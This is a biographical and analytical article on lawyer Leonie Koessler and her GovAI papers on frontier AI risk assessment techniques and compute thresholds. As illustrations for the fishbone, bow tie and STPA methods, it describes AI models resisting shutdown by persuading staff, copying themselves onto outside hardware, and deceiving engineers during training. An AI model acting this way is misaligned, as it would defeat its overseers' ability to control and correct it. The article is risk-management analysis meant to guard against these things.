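# Leonie Koessler's career and research on AI risk management

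## Legal training, the move to GovAI and the people Koessler works with

Leonie Koessler is a German-trained lawyer who works on the regulation and risk management of the most capable AI systems. Her main papers appeared in 2023 and 2024 and deal with how a company or a government should decide whether an AI system is too dangerous to train or release. She wrote them with colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation now based in London. Much of the work draws on older industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where regulators have long set written limits on how much danger they will accept. Koessler and her co-authors ask which of these industries' practices AI companies could adopt.

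### Frontier AI, risk and thresholds

These systems are called frontier AI. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), all then at GovAI, use the British government's definition, which covers general-purpose AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. In mid-2024 that meant systems like GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. An earlier version of the definition referred to "today's most advanced models". Without "today's", the frontier moves as models improve, and the systems of 2024 have long since fallen behind it. Koessler and colleagues also note that critics say the term promotes a particular worldview.

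In the same paper, Koessler and colleagues define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, so a very unlikely catastrophe may deserve more attention than a near-certain nuisance. Unlike some management standards, they don't count benefits as part of risk, and consider them only when asking how much risk is worth accepting. They also include only harm to individuals, groups and society, which leaves out a company's lawsuits and bad press.

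A year earlier, in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) had defined risk more loosely, following a corporate risk framework, as the possibility that an undesired event will occur. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at least as well as humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks.) The 2024 definition suits a discussion of limits better because it includes two quantities on which limits can be set.

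Koessler and Schuett follow ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, in dividing risk assessment into three steps. Identification means finding out what could go wrong and where it could come from. Analysis means working out the causes, the consequences and how likely they are. Evaluation means deciding whether the risk is acceptable or requires action. If a developer suspects that a new model might help terrorists acquire a biological weapon, naming that scenario is identification, estimating how much the model raises the terrorists' chances is analysis, and deciding whether that increase is acceptable is evaluation. Adding safeguards comes afterwards and is called risk treatment.

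A threshold is a value, set in advance, above which extra safety measures become necessary. Regulators and companies can define thresholds by the amount of computation used to train a model, the model's abilities, or the risk itself. The European Union's AI Act includes a training computation threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Koessler has worked on all three types, and much of her research concerns which one to use for which decision.

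### Education and first posts

The fullest account of Koessler's career is *Leonie Koessler*, a short biography that was on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford research group, in November 2025. She studied law at Humboldt University Berlin, where she took the German First Law Examination (*1. Staatsexamen*), and she holds a Master of Laws from King's College London. Her background is in EU and German law.

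Germany's first law examination, which has no exact counterpart in most English-speaking countries, comes at the end of university legal studies, usually after four or five years. It combines a state-run part on civil, criminal and public law with a university part in a field the student chooses. Someone who wants to become a judge, prosecutor or attorney then normally spends about two years in practical training (the *Referendariat*) at courts, public authorities and law firms, and sits a second state examination. Research and policy work do not require that second stage. The Oxford biography lists the first examination but not a second, as does the one GovAI had online in the same month.

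Before working on AI, Koessler was an intern at the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, which makes the final rulings on the meaning of EU law. She also worked for the German government, where she monitored how state agencies implemented federal laws. Germany's federal parliament passes most of the important laws, but the sixteen states carry them out through their own authorities, so the federal government checks whether they do so properly.

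Her first listed job with AI in its name was as a research assistant at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which studies legal questions that AI raises. According to both biographies, she was still a research affiliate there.

The biographies give no dates for these steps, and their order is only partly clear. GovAI says Koessler held the government job before she joined, but it is unclear when she did the internship, the assistantship and the London degree. The biographies also give no reason why a lawyer with a background in German administration turned to AI.

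### The 2023 fellowship and GovAI

The first firm date is 2023, when Koessler took part in GovAI's Winter Research Fellowship. According to a footnote in her paper with Schuett, published that July, she worked on it as part of the fellowship. Her contact address on the paper was still at King's College London. The paper was her first major publication, a review of the techniques that other dangerous industries use to assess risk.

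GovAI produces research for governments and AI companies and trains people for jobs in AI policy. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its executive director Ben Garfinkel says it was founded ten years earlier, when the most impressive AI systems were "more or less toys". It is a registered non-profit in the United States with a British subsidiary. It moved its UK office from Oxford to London in April 2025, ended that year with 40 full-time staff and spent $11.9 million, nearly twice as much as in 2024. Its money comes from donors such as Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

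GovAI's researchers also advise frontier AI companies on their safety policies, and some have helped to draft public rules. The recommendations Koessler wrote for GovAI address both companies and policymakers.

The seasonal fellowships are the usual way into GovAI. In 2025, they lasted three months, and each fellow carried out a supervised research project of their own choice and attended seminars and question sessions with experts. GovAI received about 18,000 applications that year for fewer than a hundred places. Competition may have been less intense in Koessler's year, since applications nearly doubled in 2025 alone. GovAI estimates that about 60% of its former fellows hold a longer-term role in AI governance a year after they finish.

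Koessler stayed in the field and became a Research Scholar at GovAI, a one-year visiting position for researchers who want time to build expertise and contacts. The biographies don't give a starting date, but she was publishing with a GovAI e-mail address by June 2024.

A single paper, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), lists Koessler at the European New School of Digital Studies in Frankfurt (Oder) as well as at GovAI. The school is part of the European University Viadrina, and an announcement on idw, a German science news service, quotes its first professor, Philipp Hacker, describing its research as "at the intersection of law, technology and social sciences". Neither biography mentions the school, and the paper does not specify whether Koessler taught, researched or studied there. Hacker is an editor of the Oxford University Press handbook for which Koessler and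 four co-authors wrote a chapter in 2024.

### The co-authors

Koessler's most frequent co-author is Jonas Schuett, who now publishes as Jonas Freund. GovAI's *Jonas Freund* page lists his earlier papers under the new name. He is also a lawyer, with a doctorate from Goethe University Frankfurt, and works on risk management at AI companies. In late November 2026 he was a Senior Research Fellow at GovAI and led its Risk Management Team. He also sits on the board of LawAI, so he and Koessler have had two institutions in common. Besides the 2023 review and the paper on risk thresholds, they co-wrote the handbook chapter *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), on how detailed the legal requirements for frontier AI should be.

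Markus Anderljung works on how governments should regulate the most capable models. According to GovAI's *Markus Anderljung* page, he was seconded to the UK Cabinet Office as an AI policy specialist and served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. That page still lists him as Director of Policy and Research, but by late November 2026 his title on GovAI's *Team* page was Principal Researcher. He wrote the risk thresholds paper and the handbook chapter with Koessler and Schuett. All three also worked on *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which is about structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use.

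Lennart Heim studies computing power and what governments can achieve by monitoring or limiting it. Heim was at GovAI when the compute thresholds paper, Heim's main joint work with Koessler, came out. The paper combines Heim's technical field with Koessler's legal one. By late November 2026, GovAI listed Heim as an adjunct fellow whose main post was associate information scientist at RAND, the American policy research institute, with a professorship at RAND's graduate school.

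### The publications

The main papers all have several authors, so the views in them belong to the group, and outsiders cannot tell who wrote which paragraph. The author lists give a rough idea of Koessler's part. She is first and corresponding author of the 2023 review and the risk thresholds paper. Heim is the contact for the compute paper, Schuett for the handbook chapter, and Marie Buhl, then also at GovAI, for the paper on safety cases.

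| Date | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Koessler and Schuett | Risk assessment techniques from other industries |
| 2024 | Heim and Koessler | Training compute as a trigger for regulation |
| June 2024 | Koessler and colleagues | Limits on acceptable risk from frontier AI |
| July 2024 | Schuett and colleagues | General principles or detailed rules for AI developers |
| October 2024 | Buhl and colleagues | Safety cases for AI systems |

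The 2023 review covers "AGI companies", meaning firms whose stated goal is to build AGI, and concentrates on catastrophic risk. The 2024 papers mostly refer to frontier AI or, in the compute paper, to general-purpose AI models, which are terms governments were using in their declarations and laws at the time. These terms describe systems by what they can do rather than by what a company says it hopes to build.

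The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also lists open-sourcing among the subjects Koessler has published on. This most likely refers to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper that Elizabeth Seger, then a researcher at GovAI, wrote with a large group of co-authors. Open-sourcing a model roughly means publishing it so that anyone can download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot take it back. According to GovAI's summary, the paper evaluates the risks and benefits of open-sourcing, as well as other ways of reaching the same goals. Because the paper has so many authors, it is weak evidence of Koessler's own views on open models.

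According to the Oxford biography, she has also presented her research to policymakers from the EU, the UK and the US government at their invitation. The biography gives no occasions or dates and mentions no resulting rule changes.

### Posts in 2025 and 2026

As of November 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page on Koessler listed her as a Predoctoral Researcher at the initiative, a Research Scholar at GovAI and a Research Affiliate at LawAI, but the page's heading called her a "Research Affiliate" of the initiative. A predoctoral researcher normally has a job in a research group and does not yet hold a doctorate, whereas an affiliate usually has a looser tie and earns a living elsewhere. GovAI's biography of her from the same month lists the LawAI affiliation but no Oxford post.

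The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would at least suit someone with her interests. It is part of the Oxford Martin School, and its *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) describes growing work on risk management and technical standards for advanced AI, led by the researcher Marta Ziosi, who had just helped draft the EU's code of practice. The initiative and GovAI also share people, including Robert Trager, who directs the initiative and appears on GovAI's team page as its lead on international governance.

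The Oxford biography may be out of date, so the three posts should be treated with some caution. It lists risk thresholds among the subjects on which Koessler had already published, and compute thresholds and the right degree of detail in regulation among her "current projects". Papers on all three came out around the middle of 2024, so the biography probably dates from about then. It was still online, perhaps unrevised, more than a year later, which makes it rather poor evidence for what Koessler was doing in November 2025, though decent evidence for 2024.

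Later GovAI sources point to the same conclusion. Its 2025 annual report does not mention her, and in late November 2026 its team page did not list her among the staff, current Research Scholars or affiliates, who include several former colleagues. Her absence is to be expected because a Research Scholar post lasts a year, but it does not show where she went, so her post at the end of 2026 is unclear.

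## The 2023 review of risk assessment techniques

Koessler and Schuett wrote *Risk assessment at AGI companies* as part of Koessler's GovAI fellowship. They review techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could use to assess catastrophic risks. They use "catastrophic" loosely to mean harm on the scale of several million deaths or a severe breakdown of the social and political order.

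In a 2023 survey that Schuett led of 51 experts, 98% agreed that the companies should assess such risks before releasing a model, and 94% agreed that they should do so before training one. There was much less advice on how to assess them. Researchers had mostly tried techniques on AI one at a time. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum had compared several in 2017, but only for the scenario in which a single superintelligent system takes over.

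### Ten techniques out of more than a hundred

Koessler and Schuett started with IEC 31010:2019, an international standard that lists risk assessment techniques, and searched the four industries' guidelines and textbooks for others. They found more than 100, though the standard contained most of the popular ones.

Koessler and Schuett used four criteria to shorten the list. They excluded techniques that cover only risks to the business itself and techniques that neglect very unlikely but extreme events. They also excluded methods for making sure that people perform routine tasks reliably, because no routine task at an AI company seemed capable of causing a catastrophe. Finally, they left out many methods for testing the reliability of hardware, which they considered a minor source of catastrophic AI risk. They add that companies should reconsider the methods for routine tasks if employees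 ever oversee a dangerous AI system as part of their job.

Of the remaining techniques, they favoured those that can account for interactions between events, combine different experts' views and help anticipate events that have never happened.

| Stage | Technique | What it involves | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Scenario analysis | Developing possible futures and examining them for risks | Recommended |
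| Identification | Fishbone method | Working backwards from a risk to its sources | Recommended |
| Identification | Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sorting risks into categories to expose gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Causal mapping | Drawing how events influence one another | Recommended |
| Analysis | Delphi technique | Collecting expert forecasts over several anonymous rounds | Strongly recommended |
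| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Estimating how each event changes the odds of the others | Encouraged |
| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Mapping causes, consequences and safeguards | Recommended |
| Analysis | System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Finding out how control over a system could fail | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Checklists | Answering standard questions before routine decisions | Encouraged |
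| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Ranking risks by likelihood and consequence | Strongly recommended |

Cross-impact analysis fits the criteria awkwardly because it usually relies on Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a model many times with random inputs. Koessler and Schuett rejected Monte Carlo simulation as a technique in its own right because it neglects unlikely events, and they admit that cross-impact analysis may have the same flaw.

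### The fishbone method

A fishbone diagram starts with something going wrong, such as an aircraft tyre failing. A group writes the failure at the head of the fish and draws a bone for each broad category of cause, often people, equipment, environment, methods, management and money. The group asks "how might that occur?" about each bone, then about each answer, until the answers stop being useful. Under equipment, someone might write "mismatched tyres", and under that, "a newer version replaced an old tyre". The group then checks the diagram for gaps and decides which causes matter most.

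Koessler and Schuett suggest that an AI company could use the fishbone method before testing a model that can act on its own. The head of the diagram might be "the model avoids shutdown", with bones for the model's dangerous abilities, the researchers and the test procedure. Under the researchers, the company might list the possibility that the model persuades someone not to switch it off. Under the procedure, it might find a change of shift during which nobody is watching. The method is probably most useful for finding mundane, easily fixed gaps like this one.

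A fishbone diagram is much less useful when causes reinforce each other. If one company's release makes a rival hurry, and the rival's haste makes the first company hurry too, the diagram cannot show the loop. The group will also miss every cause in a category it forgot to draw. On questions that people have thought about for years, asking "why?" may only organize what they already know. Since the method is quick, the review recommends that companies simply try it.

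### The Delphi technique

The Delphi technique is a way to collect estimates from experts without letting the loudest or most senior person sway the rest. The organiser sends the same questions to a group of experts, from a handful to more than a hundred, and each answers alone and gives reasons. The organiser then circulates the answers and reasons without names, and the experts may revise their estimates. The process repeats until the experts agree or stop changing their minds, which usually takes two to four rounds.

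Before a release, a company could ask how likely competitors are to respond by rushing out their own models. OpenAI had already consulted professional forecasters, who predicted before GPT-4's launch that a delay would reduce competitive pressure. Before training, a company could show experts the planned design, data and computing power and ask which dangerous abilities might emerge.

The evidence for the technique is decent for short-term questions, where it usually beats both the average of individual guesses and an unstructured discussion. For long-term forecasts, Koessler and Schuett found only one study, which covered the American mental health profession over 30 years. Its participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur, but that result is hard to judge without knowing how many a naive guesser would have got right. Unprecedented events are even harder to forecast.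 Outside experts may also need confidential information that the company won't share, and the process can take months. Koessler and Schuett still strongly recommend the technique for important decisions, preferably with outside forecasters who have a good track record.

### Bow ties, fault trees and event trees

Bow tie analysis maps an unwanted event's causes and consequences, along with the safeguards against them. The event goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The group writes controls meant to prevent the event between it and each cause, and controls meant to limit the damage between it and each consequence. Fuller versions also include conditions that could disable a control, and the maintenance or audits that keep it working.

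In one of Koessler and Schuett's examples, a model copies itself during or just after training. It might do so because it has access to spare hardware or talks a person into granting access. Preventive controls include cutting the training computers off from outside networks and requiring several people to approve access. If the model copies itself anyway, the copies might evade the off switch, and people might not know whether they had found every copy. Automated searches for copies and an incident response plan would then limit the harm.

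The bow tie diagram is easy to draw and explain, but it treats causes, consequences and controls as separate straight lines. In this example, access controls appear on both sides of the event. A model that can persuade the people who operate them to let it through might defeat both sets at once, but the diagram would still show two barriers. A finished diagram must also be kept secure, because an attacker could use it to find the gaps.

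The left half of a bow tie is in effect a fault tree and the right half an event tree. Barrett and Baum had proposed both kinds of tree for AI, but Koessler and Schuett rejected them as separate techniques. In a fault tree, engineers work backwards from a failure and connect its causes with "and" and "or". For example, a reactor loses cooling if the main pump and the backup pump both fail. An event tree runs forwards from the first fault and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works.

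Koessler and Schuett object that such trees reduce everything to yes-or-no events in straight chains, whereas catastrophic AI risk also depends on economic, political and social factors that affect one another. They concede that variations of the trees could be very useful, and that the fishbone and the bow tie are too simple in much the same way. This makes their distinction between the trees and the other two techniques rather weak. They defend it on the grounds that the fishbone adds categories of causes and the bow tie adds controls.

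### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA gives up the assumption that accidents begin with something breaking. Every part of a system may work as designed and the parts may still interact dangerously. The IEC standard does not list STPA, but Koessler and Schuett included it because it deals with such interactions. The analysis has four main steps:

1. Define the system and list the losses to prevent, the hazardous states that could lead to them and the constraints that would rule those states out. For an aircraft, a loss is a death, a hazard is leaving the runway and the constraint is staying on it.
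2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives commands, what the commands act on, how they take effect and what feedback comes back.
3. Go through the commands and ask when each would be unsafe. It may be missing, wrong for the situation or badly timed, or it may last too long or stop too soon.
4. Look for the causes, such as a faulty sensor, a command that never arrives or a controller's false picture of what is happening.

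With aircraft brakes, an unsafe case is when the crew doesn't brake by hand while the automatic brakes aren't working. The automatic controllers might fail because the wheel-speed signals briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is operating, misleading the controllers.

An AI company could run the same analysis before training an unusually capable model. The loss would be the model escaping human control, and the hazards would include the model copying itself or gaining internet access. Engineers, managers and automated monitors would be the controllers, and tests during training would be their sensors. An engineer might fail to stop the training run because the model has deceived them. A fault tree built around broken parts could easily miss this because no part has broken.

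STPA takes a long time to learn and carry out, and it has no standard procedure. Its inventors claim that it finds more causes than other techniques, but Koessler and Schuett report that this is contested and that it may find different causes rather than additional ones. They suggest starting with a bow tie and using STPA for the complicated parts.

### The trouble with risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood on one side and consequence on the other, each usually divided into three to five bands. Every cell has a priority, and a company deals first with the risks in the highest-priority cells. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend matrices because they are easy to use and let a company compare very different risks.

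Risk matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a matrix has one likelihood band that ends at 10%, a higher-priority band that starts there, and a single consequence band for 1,000 to 10,000 deaths. Risk A has a 9% chance of killing 9,000 people, and risk B has an 11% chance of killing 1,100. The expected number of deaths is 0.09 × 9,000 = 810 for A and 0.11 × 1,100 = 121 for B. The matrix ranks B higher, although A's expected death toll is almost seven times as high.

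With a consequence band this wide, the error can approach a factor of ten. Narrower bands would reduce the error, but catastrophes fall in the top band, which has no upper limit. Koessler and Schuett suggest that companies could give consequence more weight than likelihood, but this wouldn't help here because A and B are in the same consequence band.

The problem was well known before 2023. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When the more severe risks are also the less likely ones, matrices can lead to decisions that are worse than random. Koessler and Schuett describe catastrophic AI risks as unlikely but extreme, so a company's list of risks could easily show that pattern. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices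 Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example of Cox's that uses an American military standard. A one-ounce fuel leak five times an hour is rated medium and a ten-pound leak once a week is rated high, though the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

Koessler and Schuett concede that setting priorities always involves value judgments. They also acknowledge that describing a risk in more detail splits it into several smaller ones, each with a lower rating, and that two risks in the lowest category don't necessarily add up to one in the category above. They do not list reversed rankings as a limitation. Where likelihood is too uncertain, they suggest rating vulnerability (how weak the defences are) instead, but that scale also has borders between categories.

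A strong recommendation of risk matrices therefore seems too generous, at least for ranking risks. A company that can tell whether a risk's probability is above or below 10% already has a rough estimate and would do better to multiply it by the harm. If the company can only describe the probability in words, a matrix is easier to defend. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined the criticism using a real public health case, accept that matrices can promote discussion and help to tell high risks from low ones. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also accepts a matrix as one format for risk estimates, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

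### What the review leaves out, and later work

Koessler and Schuett expect risk managers in other industries to find the techniques obvious, and say that their aim is to make AI companies aware of them. They say that the techniques are not sufficient for catastrophic AI risk, and that companies also need methods made for AI, especially tests for dangerous abilities, which the review does not cover. The review also does not settle how much risk a company should accept, a question Koessler returned to in 2024.

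Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) made the largest later use of the Delphi technique on AI risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The questions covered 24 kinds of risk. Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points for each risk among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

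The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. With practical, affordable countermeasures, the estimates for five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

These figures are probably too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and many may have joined because they were worried. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do. Koessler and Schuett had recommended using forecasters with a track record for this kind of work. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a far worse catastrophe that kills around 800 million people. The ranking of the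 risks is likely to be more reliable than the percentages.

Researchers have also taken up STPA. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used it to write a set of prompts that help safety staff work out how people could lose control of an AI system. They tried the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Their analysis covers a simple control loop and leaves out self-improving systems and groups of agents. They say it is an open question whether the approach would work for AGI.

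Bow ties have also spread. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers deal with risks in AI agents, participants fill one in for a risk they have tried to reduce. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes one centred on the loss of control over a powerful agent.

Later research has returned to variations on fault and event trees. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that combines techniques closely related to these trees with ways of tracing how harm spreads through society, which is roughly the sort of variation Koessler and Schuett had thought might work. Other researchers have built nine models of cyberattack risk that break an attack into steps and estimate how much AI changes each one.

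Ziosi and colleagues nonetheless consider risk modelling for frontier AI to be at an early stage compared with risk modelling in other safety-critical industries. They cite the 2023 review for its advice on fishbone diagrams and taxonomies, and they list several problems that the borrowed techniques don't solve. One is that many AI safeguards are too new to have a record of how often they fail, whereas older industries have long experience with theirs. A company can therefore include an AI safeguard in a bow tie diagram without knowing how likely it is to work.

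## The 2024 work on compute thresholds and regulatory design

The 2024 papers have more to do with governments than the 2023 review, which gave advice to companies. Governments cannot examine every model closely, so they first need to know which ones to look at. Nobody can be sure what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it. Heim and Koessler argue that, for now, the best way to choose is to count the operations used to train each model.

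### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of mathematical operations that computers perform while training a model. An NVIDIA A100, a chip that many AI developers used in the early 2020s, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, so one chip running at that rate for a week performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations.

The usual estimate for a language model is:

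training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and fragments of words it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training algorithm works out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about:

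6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

Training the model would take about 190,000 A100s one week. The computing alone would cost about $25 million at Heim and Koessler's rough 2024 prices. The model's training compute is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations but below the 10<sup>26</sup> that American lawmakers have preferred.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large main run, and not later steps such as fine-tuning. They note that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute, and that counting it would require every company that adapts a model to measure the model's compute again. The largest increase they had seen for a large model was about 14%, which would raise the example to only 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

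This advice is now outdated, because developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning after pre-training. Lawmakers didn't follow it, and a recital in the EU's AI Act counts all computation used to improve a model before release, including to generate synthetic training data. California's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Why a regulator would use it

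Training compute tracks a model's capabilities because of scaling laws, which are patterns researchers have found in past training runs. As compute rises, the model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly, and models with lower error tend to do better on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it. More people will also rely on it, so its failures matter more.

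Each step in this argument is only a correlation. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and larger models have done worse on a few tasks. The danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, and warn that it could become even less reliable if AI moves away from deep learning or if pre-training becomes less important.

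The reasons for using training compute anyway are mostly practical. Developers can calculate it from the planned design and data before training starts, and they need the figure to budget for the run. The cloud company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the developer's code or data. Developers can train a model to underperform on an ability test, but if they cut compute without improving their methods, they get a weaker model. Because compute is expensive, most universities and start-ups would fall below a high threshold.

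Tests of a model's abilities indicate risk more directly than compute does, but nobody can run them until the model exists. Heim and Koessler also consider "effective compute", which adjusts the amount of compute for improvements in algorithms. They find it promising, but advise regulators against using it for now because researchers don't agree on how to measure it.

### A first filter only

Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use a compute threshold to identify which models need a closer look, but generally not to decide which safety measures those models ultimately need. When a model crosses the threshold, its developer should inform the government and test the model properly, and the results should determine the safeguards. A regulator may demand some precautions straight away, such as strong security against theft, but the developer should be able to drop them if the tests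 show they are unnecessary.

Other laws already work like this. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks it creates. Having that many users is a good reason to check a platform for harm, though it doesn't prove the platform is harmful. Heim and Koessler add that most AI law should not depend on compute at all. Biased hiring tools and copyright breaches are problems however small the model.

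### The thresholds in law

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since August 2026. A provider can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of users.

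In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including their security measures and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. As of July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finalised its proposed regulation to make the reports routine.

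The 10<sup>26</sup> figure survives in state law:

| Law | Threshold | Position in late 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | In force | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the federal government |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | In force since January 2026 | Transparency reports and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework |
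| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety plans and incident reports |

California uses a revenue test as well as a compute threshold to spare small companies. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework. The 400-billion-parameter model would trigger the EU's duties but none of those in the American laws.

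### Hooker's critique and the models a filter misses

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker thanks Heim and Anderljung for comments on the essay. In a revised version of their paper, Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant challenges but lacks nuance about what compute thresholds are for.

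Their reply works well for harmless models that cross the threshold. Hooker points out, for example, that a compute threshold treats two models trained with the same compute as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training. If compute is only a first filter, this hardly matters, because later tests will distinguish them. The reply is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody has to test them. The three main technical objections are all about such models.

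One problem with fixed compute thresholds is that training keeps getting more efficient. Hooker tracked models with up to 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard and found that the typical best score rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker also notes that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Comparing the models by size rather than compute exaggerates the problem. Llama's developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's on about 3.5 trillion, so by the formula above Falcon took about five times as much compute, not 22 times. Still, a fixed threshold could cover Falcon and miss Llama, the better model.

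Heim and Koessler accept that as methods improve, models of the same ability will need less compute and fall below a fixed threshold. Regulators would have to lower the threshold to keep catching them, but that would bring in many more small developers. Even an unchanged threshold catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations by the end of 2028 and 165 above 10<sup>25</sup>, which would make the lower threshold a rather weak filter.

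Tying the threshold to the largest existing model would help. On this, Heim and Koessler are closer to Hooker than the tone of their exchange suggests. They mention the option, and Hooker similarly recommends auditing the top 5–10% of models each year, ranked on several measures including compute.

A moving threshold is useful for finding new dangers. Better methods improve the largest training runs as well as smaller ones, and according to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. If so, a dangerous ability will probably appear first in a model above the threshold. The threshold is less useful a year or two later, when smaller developers can build the same ability with far less compute.

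Hooker also objects that developers can improve a model greatly by using more computation after training. They can let it reason at length before it answers, or generate many answers and pick the best. Hooker, like Heim and Koessler, cites estimates that improvements after the main training run can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. A model trained with 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations is below the EU threshold, but with a fivefold gain it would perform like one trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

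Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about 10 times lower to leave a margin. That would cover gains worth up to 10 times the training compute, but not those between 10 and 20 times. They also expect such techniques to help large models at least as much as small ones, so the ranking of models would stay roughly the same. That expectation is a reasonable defence of a threshold that moves with the frontier, but not of one fixed at 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup>.

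OpenAI released o1, a model built to reason at length before answering, soon after Heim and Koessler revised their paper. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* treats o1 as a challenge to compute thresholds. It accepts them for a temporary reporting duty but considers them probably ineffective for rules that impose real costs on developers, which is fairly close to the distinction Heim and Koessler draw.

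Distillation is the hardest objection to answer. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and uses its outputs to train a smaller "student", which can be nearly as capable. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, describes how a company could keep the student below 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It adds that this may not work, because the EU can also classify models by benchmarks and other technical tools.

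If the same company makes both models, the regulator at least knows about the teacher and can ask about the student. But the compute threshold may miss the student entirely if another company trains it on the teacher's published outputs. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute would make this problem worse, since it leaves out the teacher's compute. The EU's broader count partly addresses the problem.

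*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats all three objections and treats more efficient training as the most widely discussed threat to compute-based rules. The objections are good reasons to update a threshold often and to let regulators add models that it misses, but weaker reasons to drop it, because every alternative that measures the danger more directly requires a finished model and a lot of testing.

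The American threshold for biological models is harder to defend. Hooker reports that one model had exceeded it sixfold without seeming clearly more dangerous than its predecessors, and that a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler were also unsure about the threshold. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so many more laboratories could cross a threshold low enough to cover them, and there is little evidence that compute predicts what these tools can do.

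### Principles and rules

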